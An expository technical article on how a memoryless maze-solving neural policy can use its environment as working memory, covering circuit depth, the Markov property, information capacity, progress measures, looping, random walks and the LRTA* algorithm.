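# Acting as serial computation: how a memoryless neural policy can use its environment as working memory

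## A network without memory, acting in a maze

A neural network can control an agent without remembering anything from one step to the next. At each step, it passes an observation of the agent's surroundings through a fixed number of layers and outputs an action. The action changes the surroundings, which provide the next observation, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Engineers call this a closed loop.

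Tracing a route through a maze seems to be a serial task, since each square depends on the one before it. A network with about fifteen layers performs only about fifteen sequential operations before it outputs a move, while the route through a large maze can be more than a hundred squares long. The network may therefore be too shallow to trace the whole route in a single pass. Yet an agent controlled by such a network does reach the cheese at the other end.

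### The mouse and its maze

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained that agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error so that it collects more of a numerical reward. They wanted examples of agents that keep their skills in new situations but pursue the wrong target. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), including Alexander Turner, later examined the inside of one of the trained networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

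Maze is one of 16 games in the Procgen Benchmark, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A program generates the levels of each game. In Maze, a mouse has to find a single piece of cheese. According to *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), all Procgen games share a set of 15 actions, but 11 of them do nothing in Maze, so the mouse can only move in four directions or stand still.

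The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm. It starts from a grid of cells with a wall between every two neighbours, goes through the walls in random order, and removes a wall only if the cells on either side are not yet connected. *Performative Thinking?* (2025), which used the same algorithm for some of its test mazes, explains that this yields a fully connected maze without loops. Because there are no loops, exactly one simple path (a path that visits no square twice) joins any two squares. So at every square other than the cheese's, one open neighbour is closer to the cheese by path and all the others are farther away.

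Mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and walls fill the rest of the 25×25 game grid when the maze is smaller. Cells occupy every second row and column, so the largest maze has 13×13 = 169 cells. Joining them without a loop takes 168 openings, which makes 337 open squares.

Mini and colleagues mainly studied a network trained with the cheese in a random free square of the top-right 5×5 corner, whereas in the original game the cheese can be anywhere. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the attempt. Training ran for 200 million moves on 100,000 generated mazes. When the experimenters later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes ignored it and went to the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of 5,239 test mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge.

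### What the network computes in one pass

The network uses the IMPALA design. Its input is a 64×64-pixel colour image of the whole maze, so each grid square is between two and three pixels wide. The main part consists of 15 convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image so that each output depends on a 3×3 neighbourhood in the layer below. *Impoola* (2025) describes their arrangement in three blocks, each with one convolution, a pooling operation that shrinks the image, and two residual units of two convolutions apiece. A residual unit adds its input to its output. Two fully connected layers follow. The first outputs 256 numbers and the second turns these into a score for each of the 15 actions, as the layer table in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) shows for a wider version of the same design.

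The network has 17 layers with trained weights and about 3.5 million weights in all. Langosco and colleagues left out the component of the original IMPALA agent that carried information from one moment to the next.

A policy maps what an agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. The maze network outputs probabilities, and the program that runs the game draws a move from them. Each step consists of one observation and one action. An episode is the sequence of steps from start to finish. In Maze, it ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or after 500 steps, the limit in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022). The environment state is everything about the environment that can change from one step to the next. The walls and the cheese stay in place during an episode, so apart from the step count, the state is the position of the mouse.

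A feedforward network passes its signal once through a fixed number of layers and keeps nothing afterwards, whereas a recurrent network keeps an internal state from one step to the next. A policy is memoryless if its action depends only on the current observation. A feedforward network can still have a short memory if its input includes, for example, the last four images. The maze network receives one image at a time, so its policy is memoryless.

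Per-step depth is the length of the longest chain of operations within one pass through the network, where each operation needs the result of the one before. Complexity theorists use the same measure for circuits of logic gates. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) defines a circuit's depth as the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Making a layer wider lets more operations run in parallel but doesn't increase the depth. If each layer counts as one operation, the maze network has a per-step depth of about 17.

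### Why the best policy needs no memory

In this maze, a mouse without memory need not do worse than one that can recall where it has been. This is because of the Markov property, which means that the future is independent of the past given the present state. *How to Disentangle the Past and the Future* illustrates this with a laptop. Someone who remembers copying a presentation onto it can predict better than a colleague whether the file will be there at the meeting. Once the colleague opens the laptop and sees the file, she can predict this equally well without knowing how it got there.

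For a problem with actions and rewards, the property says that the probabilities of the next state and the next reward depend on the current state and the current action alone. Such a problem is a Markov decision process. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The Act of Remembering*, write these probabilities as p(s′, r | s, a), where s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. The best total reward that an agent can expect after taking action a in state s then satisfies

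Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)],

where the sum runs over all next states and rewards, the maximum over all next actions a′, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for slightly less. Nothing in this equation refers to how the agent came to be in s. Suppose an agent did better after one history ending in s than after another. It could copy the better continuation in both cases, with the same prospects. A rule that takes the action with the highest Q in each state therefore does as well as any rule that consults the past.

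Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a mouse that needs d more steps to reach the cheese can collect a discounted reward of at most 10 × 0.999^(d−1). At 100 steps, the maximum is 9.06. A step in the wrong direction adds two steps, one out and one back, and lowers the maximum to 9.04. The difference is small, but the best neighbouring square is the same whichever way the mouse came.

With a 500-step limit, the best action can in principle depend on the number of steps left, which the picture does not show. It does not here, because the shortest route is best however many steps remain, and no shortest path in a maze with 337 open squares comes near 500 steps.

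The argument requires the observation to reveal the state, as it does in Maze, where each image shows the walls, the mouse and the cheese. Cobbe and colleagues report that in Procgen's default games, policies without recurrence do about as well as recurrent ones. They also made a harder variant of Maze that shows only a small patch around the mouse, and in that variant agents solve levels reliably only if they use memory. Two junctions can look identical in the patch but require opposite turns, and a memoryless policy must treat them alike. Toro Icarte and colleagues, citing work from the 1990s, note that in partially observed problems generally, the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy that uses the whole history.

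### A policy can exist and still be out of reach

So there is a memoryless policy, a function from images to moves, that takes the mouse to the cheese by the shortest route from any square of any maze. But a network of a given depth and reasonable width may not be able to compute that function.

Feng and Zhong built 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of short logical clauses, into a family of Markov decision processes. The rules of these environments are simple enough for a network with a constant number of layers to represent. An optimal policy always exists, but representing it is NP-complete. No network with a constant number of layers and a size polynomial in the size of the problem can do it, assuming, as is standard, that such networks cannot solve NP-complete problems. In a second family of environments, a shallow network can represent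 the optimal policy, but computing the optimal value, the total reward that the policy will bring in, is too hard for it.

Solving a maze is far easier than 3-SAT, and the main question is how the required depth grows with the length of the path. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, trained networks to mark the whole solution of a maze in one pass, and counted an answer as correct only if every pixel was right. At a fixed depth, accuracy fell as the mazes grew from 9×9 to 13×13. In one version of the experiment, on the small mazes, feedforward networks with 8 layers solved 75.6 percent and those with 20 layers solved 95.0 percent. Accuracy kept rising beyond 20 layers, even though twelve 3×3 convolutions already span the largest of these mazes, so depth did more than let each output draw on a larger part of the image. Their "recurrent"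 networks repeat the same layers on a single input and carry nothing from one step of an episode to the next. A network acting in a maze has an easier task than marking the entire path, since it has to find only the next square.

Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, tested policies that output one action at a time to move trucks between cities on a road graph. A three-layer policy trained on graphs of fewer than 10 cities succeeded every time with 10 cities, but only 30 percent of the time with 30 and 23 percent with 50. A policy whose depth grew with the size of the graph succeeded every time at all three sizes. According to Mao and colleagues, following a path by applying one rule repeatedly takes a depth proportional to the path's length. These trucks also acted in a closed loop, so acting does not make every shallow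 policy succeed. Their task was harder than the mouse's, though, because the graphs were not strongly connected and a truck that took a wrong turn could not always come back.

Networks that plan internally need far more layers still. In *Highway Value Iteration Networks* (2024), where each layer carries out one round of a planning algorithm, success on 25×25 mazes with shortest paths of 130 to 230 steps rose by 69 percentage points when depth increased from 60 to 300 layers. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (2024) reports the same pattern for paths of length 200, where 300 layers did much better than 100. This evidence applies less to other designs, because these networks need many layers to carry information about the goal, which the planning algorithm spreads only a little way per round.

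None of this proves that 17 layers are too few. Mao and colleagues describe a shortcut for mazes without loops. A walker who always turns right passes along the corridors in a fixed order, and a policy that has this order needs only a constant number of layers to pick the next move. The maze network, however, receives pixels and would have to work out the order itself. A network could also save depth by joining up segments, finding first which squares lie one step apart, then two, then four. Nine such rounds cover 337 squares. But this method tracks more than 56,000 pairs of squares, and the layer that Mini and colleagues examined about halfway through the network holds 32,768 numbers. Fitting the pairs into that layer would be difficult at best, and the network would also have to learn the method from rewards alone.

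Perhaps, then, the network computes something simpler at each square, such as a rough direction, and relies on repeated steps for the rest, never tracing the route. An episode of 200 steps can pass information through as many as 200 × 17 = 3,400 layers in a row, provided that each step leaves something behind that the next one can use. What does acting repeatedly add to what the network can compute in one pass? If it adds a good deal, is the addition a search toward a goal, with possibilities tried and compared, or a series of local reactions that happens to end at the cheese?

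## What is carried from one step to the next

### An episode as one long circuit

Write s(t) for the environment state at step t, π for the policy, and T for the rule by which the environment turns a state and an action into the next state. The closed loop is then

s(t+1) = T(s(t), π(s(t))).

In Maze, T moves the mouse one square if that square is open and leaves it in place if a wall is there. Cobbe and colleagues note that T is deterministic in every Procgen game. The policy is random, because the program samples each move from the network's probabilities, but the random numbers used for sampling can be treated as another input, fixed in advance. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to replay an episode exactly, or to change one detail at a chosen step and observe what follows.

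Applying the equation repeatedly gives s(3) in terms of s(2), s(2) in terms of s(1), and so on. The whole episode can be drawn as a single circuit in which copies of the network alternate with copies of T. The serial depth of the episode is the length of the longest chain of operations in this circuit. If one pass through the network has depth d and T has depth e, the serial depth over N steps is at most N·(d + e). In Maze, e is small and d is about 17, so the serial depth is about N·d. Elsewhere e can be large. For example, an agent that presses the equals key on a calculator sets off a long computation outside the network.

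The unrolled circuit looks like a recurrent network, since the same weights act at every step and each copy starts from what the previous one left, but the information it carries sits in the environment rather than inside the network. In *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv draw the unrolled loop with nodes for the agent's sensors, its actions, its internal memory and the rest of the world. Information can pass from one step to the next through the memory or through the world, so an agent without memory has only the world. *How to Disentangle the Past and the Future* likewise states that everything linking a memoryless agent's past to its future flows through the environment.

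N·d is therefore an upper limit. An episode reaches it only if each pass uses something that the previous pass put into the state, and most of what a pass computes never enters the state. About halfway through the maze network, Mini and colleagues found eleven channels (grids of numbers that each respond to one kind of pattern) that track the position of the cheese. Overwriting a single number in one of these channels often sent the mouse somewhere else, so the later layers do use this information. It is lost when the pass ends, so at the next step the network locates the cheese again from the pixels, even though the cheese hasn't moved.

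The network's uncertainty disappears too. Suppose that at a junction it assigns probability 0.6 to going left and 0.4 to going up, and the sampled action is left. The next image shows the mouse one square to the left, but not how close the choice was.

### How many bits the maze can hold

A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits of information. The mouse has five distinct moves, counting standing still, so one step can put at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits into the environment. Only a four-way junction allows that much. In a corridor, moving into either wall has the same effect as standing still, so there are three outcomes and at most about 1.6 bits. A dead end has two outcomes and allows at most 1 bit. A loop-free maze with 337 open squares has 336 connections between neighbouring squares, so each square has just under two open neighbours on average, and the average over all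 squares cannot exceed about 1.6 bits per step.

In artificial life research, this quantity is called empowerment. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) defines it as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings, which is the most information the actions can reliably pass to what the agent senses afterwards. If T is deterministic and the agent sees the whole state, its empowerment over one step is log₂ of the number of states it can reach in that step.

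In the largest maze the mouse can stand on any of the 337 open squares, so its position can store log₂ 337 ≈ 8.4 bits. The walls hold far more information, up to 312 bits, because the generator can remove or leave each of the 312 walls between neighbouring cells. But the mouse cannot change a wall or move the cheese, so the network reads these as input again at each step, and only the mouse's position can carry a result from one pass to the next.

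Carrying 8.4 bits from one step to the next is enough for walking to the cheese, because the best move in a given maze depends only on the mouse's position. But position does not record failed attempts. At the junction, a mouse that has just left a dead end is in the same state as one that has not yet entered it, so the network gives the same probabilities in both cases. A policy without randomness that entered the dead end once would therefore enter it again.

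### Sorting a list by swapping neighbours

In the maze, the state records where the mouse is and little else. A list of numbers shows more clearly how an environment can hold the intermediate results of a computation. Suppose a memoryless policy observes the whole list, and each action swaps two neighbouring items. At each step, the policy swaps the first neighbouring pair from the left in which the left number is larger. If there is no such pair, it stops.

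Starting from [3, 1, 2], the rule finds the pair 3, 1 in the wrong order and swaps it, which gives [1, 3, 2]. At the next step it passes over 1, 3, which is in order, and swaps 3, 2, which gives [1, 2, 3]. At the third step it finds no pair in the wrong order and stops. The rule keeps no record of having swapped 3 and 1, and it doesn't need one because the list itself now has them in order.

A longer run shows that the rule follows a known algorithm. From [4, 3, 2, 1] the list passes through

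[3, 4, 2, 1] → [3, 2, 4, 1] → [2, 3, 4, 1] → [2, 3, 1, 4] → [2, 1, 3, 4] → [1, 2, 3, 4].

The front part of the list is in order and grows by one item at a time, as each new item moves left until it fits. This is insertion sort. The textbook version keeps pointers to the item it is inserting and to that item's place in the list. The swapping rule has no pointers, so it repeats comparisons at every step, scanning from the left to find the item's place again. The scan works because the first out-of-order pair always contains the item being inserted.

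Swapping two neighbours changes the relative order of only those two items, so each swap corrects exactly one pair. Eight items form 28 pairs. If the list starts in reverse order, all 28 are wrong and the rule needs 28 swaps, each made after observing the result of the previous one. A circuit whose gates accept any number of inputs can compute a single step at the same depth however long the list is, because it compares all neighbouring pairs at once and then picks the leftmost wrong one. Eight different numbers can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders, so the order of the list stores about 15.3 bits, nearly twice as much as the mouse's position does. Each step chooses among seven swaps and stopping, so it writes at most 3 bits.

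Sorting does not need a long serial computation, even though the loop takes 28 steps. In a small fixed number of layers, a network that can add could compare every pair of items in parallel, count how many items are smaller than each one, and so find each item's final place. That network would need more comparisons per pass and would have to output the whole order at once. The loop uses a simpler network and a smaller output per pass, but takes more steps.

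*On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Bohde, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks do better when they receive only the current state. The networks were trained to imitate 30 textbook algorithms step by step. At each step the network predicts the algorithm's next state, and this prediction becomes part of the next step's input. Earlier designs also passed the network's internal activations to the next step. Bohde and colleagues argued that these activations can only add noise, because the state already determines what comes next. When they stopped passing them on, scores on inputs much larger than those in training improved for 23 of the 30 algorithms, including by 24.6 percentage points for insertion sort and 13.2 for bubble sort.

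Their network did worse than the older design on several other algorithms, including one that finds shortest paths between all pairs of points. Early in training, it predicted intermediate states badly, and the errors accumulated from step to step. The swapping rule is less prone to this problem because the network only chooses a swap, and the environment carries it out exactly. A mistaken swap stays in the list, but the rule can start from any order, so later steps correct the mistake.

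### Writing, keeping and reading

The unrolled circuit also shows what an environment must do to serve as working memory. Suppose a pass at one step computes a result that could be either x or y, and a later pass needs to know which. The two results must lead to different actions, and those actions to different states, or the agent has written nothing. The environment must keep the states different until the later step, and the later observation must then differ as well, or the agent cannot read what it wrote. If any of these conditions fails, the later pass receives the same input in both cases, so a memoryless network computes the same output. If all of them hold, the later input differs, although the network may not use the difference.

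Information about the result can be lost at each link of the chain but never gained, so the later observation carries no more of it than the link with the least capacity can transmit. A memoryless policy must also read and use the information within one pass. A note that the agent can see only at one end of a corridor does not help it at the other end, unless the agent carries the content there in some other form, such as the side of the corridor it walks on.

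A policy can fail to read information that its environment has kept. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained a network to add numbers on a scratch pad, a grid with two rows for the inputs, one for carried digits and one for the answer. Each row has a pointer to one column, and the network sees only the four cells under the pointers. To add 96 and 125, it starts with 6 + 5, writes 1 in the answer row, moves the carry pointer one column left, writes the carried 1, and moves the pointer back. Then it shifts all four pointers left.

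The four visible cells are identical just before the network writes the carried digit and just after it has written the digit and the pointer has returned. In the first case the network should write the carry, and in the second it should go on to the next column. The cell that differs is one column away and out of view, so a memoryless policy with this view could not follow the procedure. Reed and de Freitas used a recurrent network, which also keeps track of the subprogram it is running, and they point out that the current observation is often not enough to choose the next action. A view of the whole pad would remove the ambiguity in this example.

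### Position, changed objects and marks

The simplest place for an agent to store information is its own position. Nolfi (2002), in *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents*, argues that agents without any internal state can solve fairly complex tasks because their movements partly determine what they sense next. Déletang and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that had no memory layer. At the start of a wide corridor, the agent saw a floor tile of grass or sand, which indicated whether to turn left or right at the far end, where the tile was out of sight. The agent solved the task with a probability of about 0.98 to 0.99 by walking along the wall on the correct side. When the experimenters pushed it to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor, it lost this information and reached the correct end with a probability of 0.107 after grass and 0.004 after sand. A second agent with internal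 memory went back after the push and still chose correctly in 99.6 percent of cases.

Klyubin and colleagues measured such storage in bits. Their agents moved on an unbounded grid and sensed only which neighbouring square had the strongest signal from a source, so one reading gave at most 2 bits. Each agent had a small internal memory, which the experimenters filled with random content. They let the agent move for 15 steps, erased the memory, and after another 15 steps measured how much of the content the agent had recovered. An evolutionary search found controllers that could recover some of it. Outside the agent's memory, only its position had changed, and because one sensor reading gave so little information, the agent had to move to read that position.

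Changes to objects remain after the agent leaves. In another experiment, Klyubin and colleagues gave one agent a box to push, then replaced it with a second agent after 15 steps. The first agent could pass information to the second only through the position of the box. The successful pairs almost always used the same code, with the box either left in the middle or pushed north, east, south or west. At most 1 bit got through when the first agent started from a random square, and more got through when it always started at the source. The sorted list is another example of storing information in objects, since each swap changes the objects being sorted and records progress as a by-product.

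A mark is a change the agent makes to its environment and can read later, and it may have no other use. Suppose the mouse could drop a crumb on any square it visits and the image showed the crumbs. Each of the 337 squares would then be marked or unmarked, so the state could store 337 bits on top of the 8.4 bits of position. The mouse could then tell visited dead ends from unvisited ones. Writing would still be slow, because five moves, each with or without a crumb, give ten options per step, which carry at most 3.3 bits.

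An agent can also leave marks without choosing to. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) made a path appear wherever their agent went and fade with time. The agent saw only the nine squares around it and was rewarded only for reaching a goal. An agent with 256 adjustable weights per action and a visible path did at least as well as a larger agent without a visible path. Fading limits how long the environment keeps a mark, but it also clears away old ones. Martin and colleagues found weaker evidence of the effect with 400 weights, so this experiment alone does not show that it holds across agents of different sizes.

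To leave deliberate marks, the agent needs actions for writing. *Learning Policies with External Memory* adds a few memory bits to the agent's observations and lets the agent set them. The agent can set a bit in a separate step or during an ordinary move. Doing both at once saves steps but gives the policy more combinations of actions to choose from. Toro Icarte and colleagues define this kind of memory generally as a set of possible contents, a set of writing actions, and a rule that updates the contents. They show that if the memory is expressive enough, the best memoryless policy that uses it does as well as the best policy with access to the whole history. To reach that performance, the agent still has to learn what to write.

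Language-model agents that write and run software use both changed objects and marks to carry information between steps. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), these agents keep drafts, terminal state and other working files outside the prompt, the text the model receives as input. A half-finished program is part of the task, like the half-sorted list, whereas a plan saved to a file is a mark. When the prompt resets, the agent can resume work from the files, but it loses any hypothesis it did not write down.

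## When local steps reach the target and when they loop

### A number that falls with every step

A memoryless policy can be guaranteed to reach its target even if no single pass through the network computes the route. One way to prove that a given policy always reaches its target is to find a progress measure, a number assigned to each environment state that decreases with every step the policy takes and reaches zero at the target.

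Let M(s) be a non-negative whole number for every state s. Suppose that M is zero only at the target, and that from any other state the policy's action leads to a state with a smaller M. Each step before arrival lowers M by at least 1, and M cannot go below zero, so the agent reaches the target within M(s(0)) steps. This argument requires whole numbers, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … falls at every step but never reaches zero.

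For the policy that sorts a list by swapping neighbours, M is the number of pairs in the wrong order, and each swap lowers it by 1. In a maze, M can be the path distance, the number of moves on the shortest route to the cheese. A policy that always steps to a neighbouring square with a smaller path distance arrives in exactly M(s(0)) steps.

The network does not have to calculate M. The swapping rule, for example, lowers the number of wrong pairs without ever counting them. It can safely swap any neighbouring pair that is in the wrong order, whatever the rest of the list looks like. In a maze, the correct choice between two neighbouring squares can depend on a wall at the other end, so each correct step may be hard to compute, even though correct steps are bound to add up to a complete route.

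The proof doesn't depend on how the agent reached its present state, so it still applies after any disturbance. If someone lifts the mouse off its route and puts it down 40 moves from the cheese, it reaches the cheese within 40 moves. If the mouse were instead carrying out, without looking, a list of moves that a planner computed at the start, one such disturbance would make it fail. However, the agent must still be able to read the target from the state. The push that misled the corridor agent of Déletang and colleagues erased its only record of the target.

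Some randomness does little harm. Suppose each step lowers the path distance by 1 with probability 0.9 and raises it by 1 with probability 0.1. The distance falls by 0.8 per step on average, so a route of 100 squares takes about 125 steps.

### A wall in the way

Straight-line distance is easier to read off an image than path distance, and it often points the same way. The smallest Maze levels are enough to show where it fails. A 3×3 level has four cells in its corners and three openings between them, which makes a U-shaped corridor of seven squares:

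```
3 4 5
2 # 6
1 # 7
```

The mouse starts on square 1 and the cheese is two squares away on square 7, but a wall separates them and the route takes six moves. The straight-line distance to the cheese is 2 at square 1, about 2.2 at square 2 and about 2.8 at square 3, so the route first leads away from the cheese. Square 1 is a local minimum, a state that has a lower value than all its neighbours but is not the target. A mouse that always moves to the neighbouring square with the shortest straight-line distance to the cheese goes to square 2, returns to square 1 because it is nearer than square 3, and repeats these two moves forever.

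Mini and colleagues studied the trained maze network's choices at squares where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. The network was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for path distance. This result is about the choice between two destinations, so it does not show that the mouse steers by straight-line distance within a route.

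### A repeated state repeats for ever

The mouse that goes back and forth between squares 1 and 2 is an example of a general rule. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, the next state is a fixed function of the current one, s(t+1) = f(s(t)). Suppose the agent is in the same state at steps i and j. Then s(i+1) = f(s(i)) = f(s(j)) = s(j+1), and so on for every later step. The agent therefore repeats the states from step i to step j forever, and if the target is not among them, the agent never reaches it.

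In an environment with N states, an agent that has not reached the target after N − 1 steps must have repeated a state. In the largest maze, which has 337 open squares, a deterministic memoryless policy therefore either reaches the cheese within 336 steps or never does.

Conversely, if a deterministic memoryless policy succeeds from every state, the number of steps it still needs is a progress measure. This holds whatever happens inside the network, so the existence of a progress measure is no evidence that the network represents a distance.

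The rule is much stricter in mazes without loops. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* notes that such a maze is a tree, so finding the shortest route is the same task as finding any route. A mouse that enters a branch without the cheese can leave only through the junction where it entered. If only its position changes, a deterministic memoryless policy will make the same mistake again at that junction. It will also fail if it stands still or walks into a wall even once. The policy therefore succeeds only if it never enters a dead end, and when it succeeds it takes the shortest route.

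To avoid dead ends, the network has to recognise them before entering them. The network in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, which applies the same layers repeatedly to one image, appeared to do this by dead-end filling. This method treats every square with a single open neighbour as a wall, except the start and the target, and repeats until only the route is left. Each round shortens a dead end by one square, so a 17-layer network that used one layer per round would recognise dead ends up to about 17 squares deep and could mistake a deeper one for a way through.

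All this assumes that nothing else in the image changes. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* lists the mouse, the maze layout and the goal as the contents of the image, but does not specify whether the image shows which way the mouse faces. If the game mirrors the picture of the mouse after a move to the left or right, as games of this kind often do, the state has one more bit, and the mouse can pass the same square twice without repeating a state. For example, it could enter a dead end to the right of a junction, come back facing left, and then take the upward branch, because "at the junction, facing left" is a new state. The extra bit does not help with a dead end that runs straight up, because the mouse comes back down facing the same way as before, so the result still holds there.

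A full compass heading would remove the restriction. Koenig and Simmons (1998), in *Solving Robot Navigation Problems with Initial Pose Uncertainty Using Real-Time Heuristic Search*, studied maze robots whose state is a square and one of four orientations. A robot that knows its orientation and sees the walls around it can follow the right-hand wall without memory. In a loop-free maze, it passes through every dead end and travels along each connection once in each direction. In the largest Procgen maze this takes at most 2 × 336 = 672 moves, not counting turns, though Maze ends an episode after 500.

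### Escaping by chance

The game program samples the maze network's moves, so the same state can lead to different actions and the looping argument no longer applies. If every open move has a positive probability everywhere, the mouse reaches the cheese with probability 1, given unlimited time. The time it needs depends on the probabilities.

A mouse with no preference moves to each open neighbouring square with equal probability. Let x and y be neighbouring squares, and let m be the number of connections on x's side of the maze, not counting the one between x and y. The mouse needs 2m + 1 moves on average to get from x to y. If x is a dead end, m is 0 and the only possible move leads to y. Otherwise each other neighbour of x leads into a branch, and the mouse makes on average one excursion into each branch before it steps to y. If a branch has n connections beyond its first square, an excursion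 takes one move in and, by the same formula, an average of 2n + 1 moves back. That is two moves per connection, counting the one to x, so the excursions take 2m moves on average and the step to y brings the total to 2m + 1.

The return from y to x takes 2m′ + 1 moves, where m′ counts the connections on y's side. Together the two crossings take 2(m + m′ + 1) moves, which is twice the number of connections in the whole maze. Two squares at path distance d have d such crossings between them, and so

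average time there and back = 2 × (number of connections) × d.

This is the commute-time formula for trees. In the U-shaped maze, it gives an average round trip of 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 moves, or 36 each way by symmetry, for a six-move route. In the largest maze, which has 336 connections, a round trip between two squares 100 moves apart takes 67,200 moves on average. A mouse without preferences would rarely find distant cheese within 500 steps.

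Such a mouse gets out of a single dead end much more quickly. From the end of a corridor L squares deep, it needs L² moves on average to get back to the junction, or 100 moves if the corridor is ten squares deep.

A policy that prefers the wrong direction does far worse. Suppose the network moves the mouse further into the corridor with probability 0.9 and back out with probability 0.1, and turns it round at once at the end. Let E be the average time to get one square closer to the junction, and E′ the same quantity for the next square further in. With probability 0.1 the mouse makes the outward move immediately. Otherwise it spends one move going in, E′ moves coming back, and then has to start again. Hence

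E = 1 + 0.9 (E′ + E), which gives E = 10 + 9E′.

Starting at the end of the corridor and moving outward, the values of E are 1, 19, 181 and 1,639, and each extra square multiplies the time by about nine. In general the factor is p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of moving inward, so a weaker preference of p = 0.6 gives a factor of only 1.5.

In Procgen mazes, junctions and dead ends always lie on cells, and cells are two squares apart, so every corridor between a junction and a dead end has an even length. With the 0.9 policy, the mouse needs 20 moves on average to get from the dead end back to the junction if the corridor is two squares long, 1,840 if it is four and 149,460 if it is six. Under a limit of 500 steps, this mouse escapes the shortest dead ends by chance but almost never escapes longer ones.

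After the mouse leaves a dead end, it has no record of having entered it. If the network chooses the dead end at the junction with probability 0.9 and the way on with probability 0.1, the mouse enters the dead end nine times on average before it takes the other branch. Mini and colleagues mention that in certain mazes their network goes neither to the cheese nor to the top-right corner. A steady preference for some other region would produce this behaviour, although they do not establish the cause.

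Randomness is more useful when the agent cannot see the whole state. Williams and Singh tested this on several small problems in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*. In one, two states look identical, and a policy that always takes the same action loses 1 point per step, while a policy that tosses a fair coin breaks even. In another, an agent on a grid of 11 squares senses little more than whether there are walls to its east and west. The best deterministic memoryless policy earns 0.024 per step on average, the random policy their algorithm learned earns 0.047, and an earlier method with memory earns 0.12. In a fully observed maze, some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal, so random moves can only help an imperfect policy.

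### Learning Real-Time A*

An agent that can store numbers does not need luck. Korf, in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, describes an algorithm called Learning Real-Time A*, or LRTA*. It keeps an estimate of the distance to the target for each state, and corrects these estimates while the agent moves. The initial estimates come from a simple rule, such as the number of moves the mouse would need if there were no walls. At each step, the agent does the following:

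1. For each neighbouring state, it adds 1, the cost of the move, to the estimate for that state. If it has no stored estimate, it uses the initial one.
2. It stores the smallest of these sums as the new estimate for the state it is in.
3. It moves to the neighbour that gave the smallest sum, breaking ties in any way, and starts again unless it has reached the target.

In the U-shaped maze, the initial estimates for squares 1 to 7 are 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows a run from square 1. The only tie comes at the second move, and the mouse breaks it by going back.

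| Move | Mouse on | Sum for each neighbour | New estimate | Mouse goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | square 2: 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | square 1: 5, square 3: 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | square 2: 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | square 1: 7, square 3: 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | square 2: 6, square 4: 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | square 3: 5, square 5: 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | square 4: 4, square 6: 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | square 5: 3, square 7: 1 | 1 | 7 |

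A mouse with fixed estimates would go back and forth between squares 1 and 2 forever. LRTA* raises the estimate for square 1 from 2 to 4 and then to 6. By the fourth move, square 1 looks worse than square 3, so the mouse leaves. The algorithm raises the estimates in a local minimum until it is no longer a minimum.

Korf proves that this always works if the number of states is finite, the costs are positive, the initial estimates are finite, and the agent can reach the target from every state. Mazes meet these conditions, but the road graphs of Mao and colleagues do not, because a truck could not always return from a wrong turn. For the proof, suppose the agent went round a cycle for ever. Each time it leaves a state, it sets that state's estimate to the next state's estimate plus the cost of the move. The state with the lowest estimate on the cycle leads to one with an estimate at least as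 high, so the agent must raise the lowest estimate when it leaves that state. Every trip round the cycle therefore raises the lowest value on it, and all the values on the cycle grow without limit. Eventually a neighbour outside the cycle has a lower estimate than the next state on it, and the agent leaves the cycle.

The sum of the stored estimates for all squares except the one the mouse is on also measures progress. Each move adds the updated estimate of the square the mouse leaves and removes the estimate of the square it enters. The added estimate is 1 higher than the removed one, so the sum rises by exactly 1 per move. If the initial estimates do not exceed the true path distances, the later ones do not either, so the sum can never exceed the total of all path distances. The gap between the sum and this total is a whole number that falls by 1 with every move. In the U-shaped maze, the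 sum starts at 13 and the path distances total 21, so the mouse arrives within 8 moves, as it did in the table.

This progress measure depends on both the mouse's position and the stored estimates. The mouse visits squares 1 and 2 twice each, but with different estimates each time, so the looping argument does not apply. Each step takes only one addition and one comparison among at most four neighbours, however large the maze is. A very shallow network could do this if something else stored the numbers.

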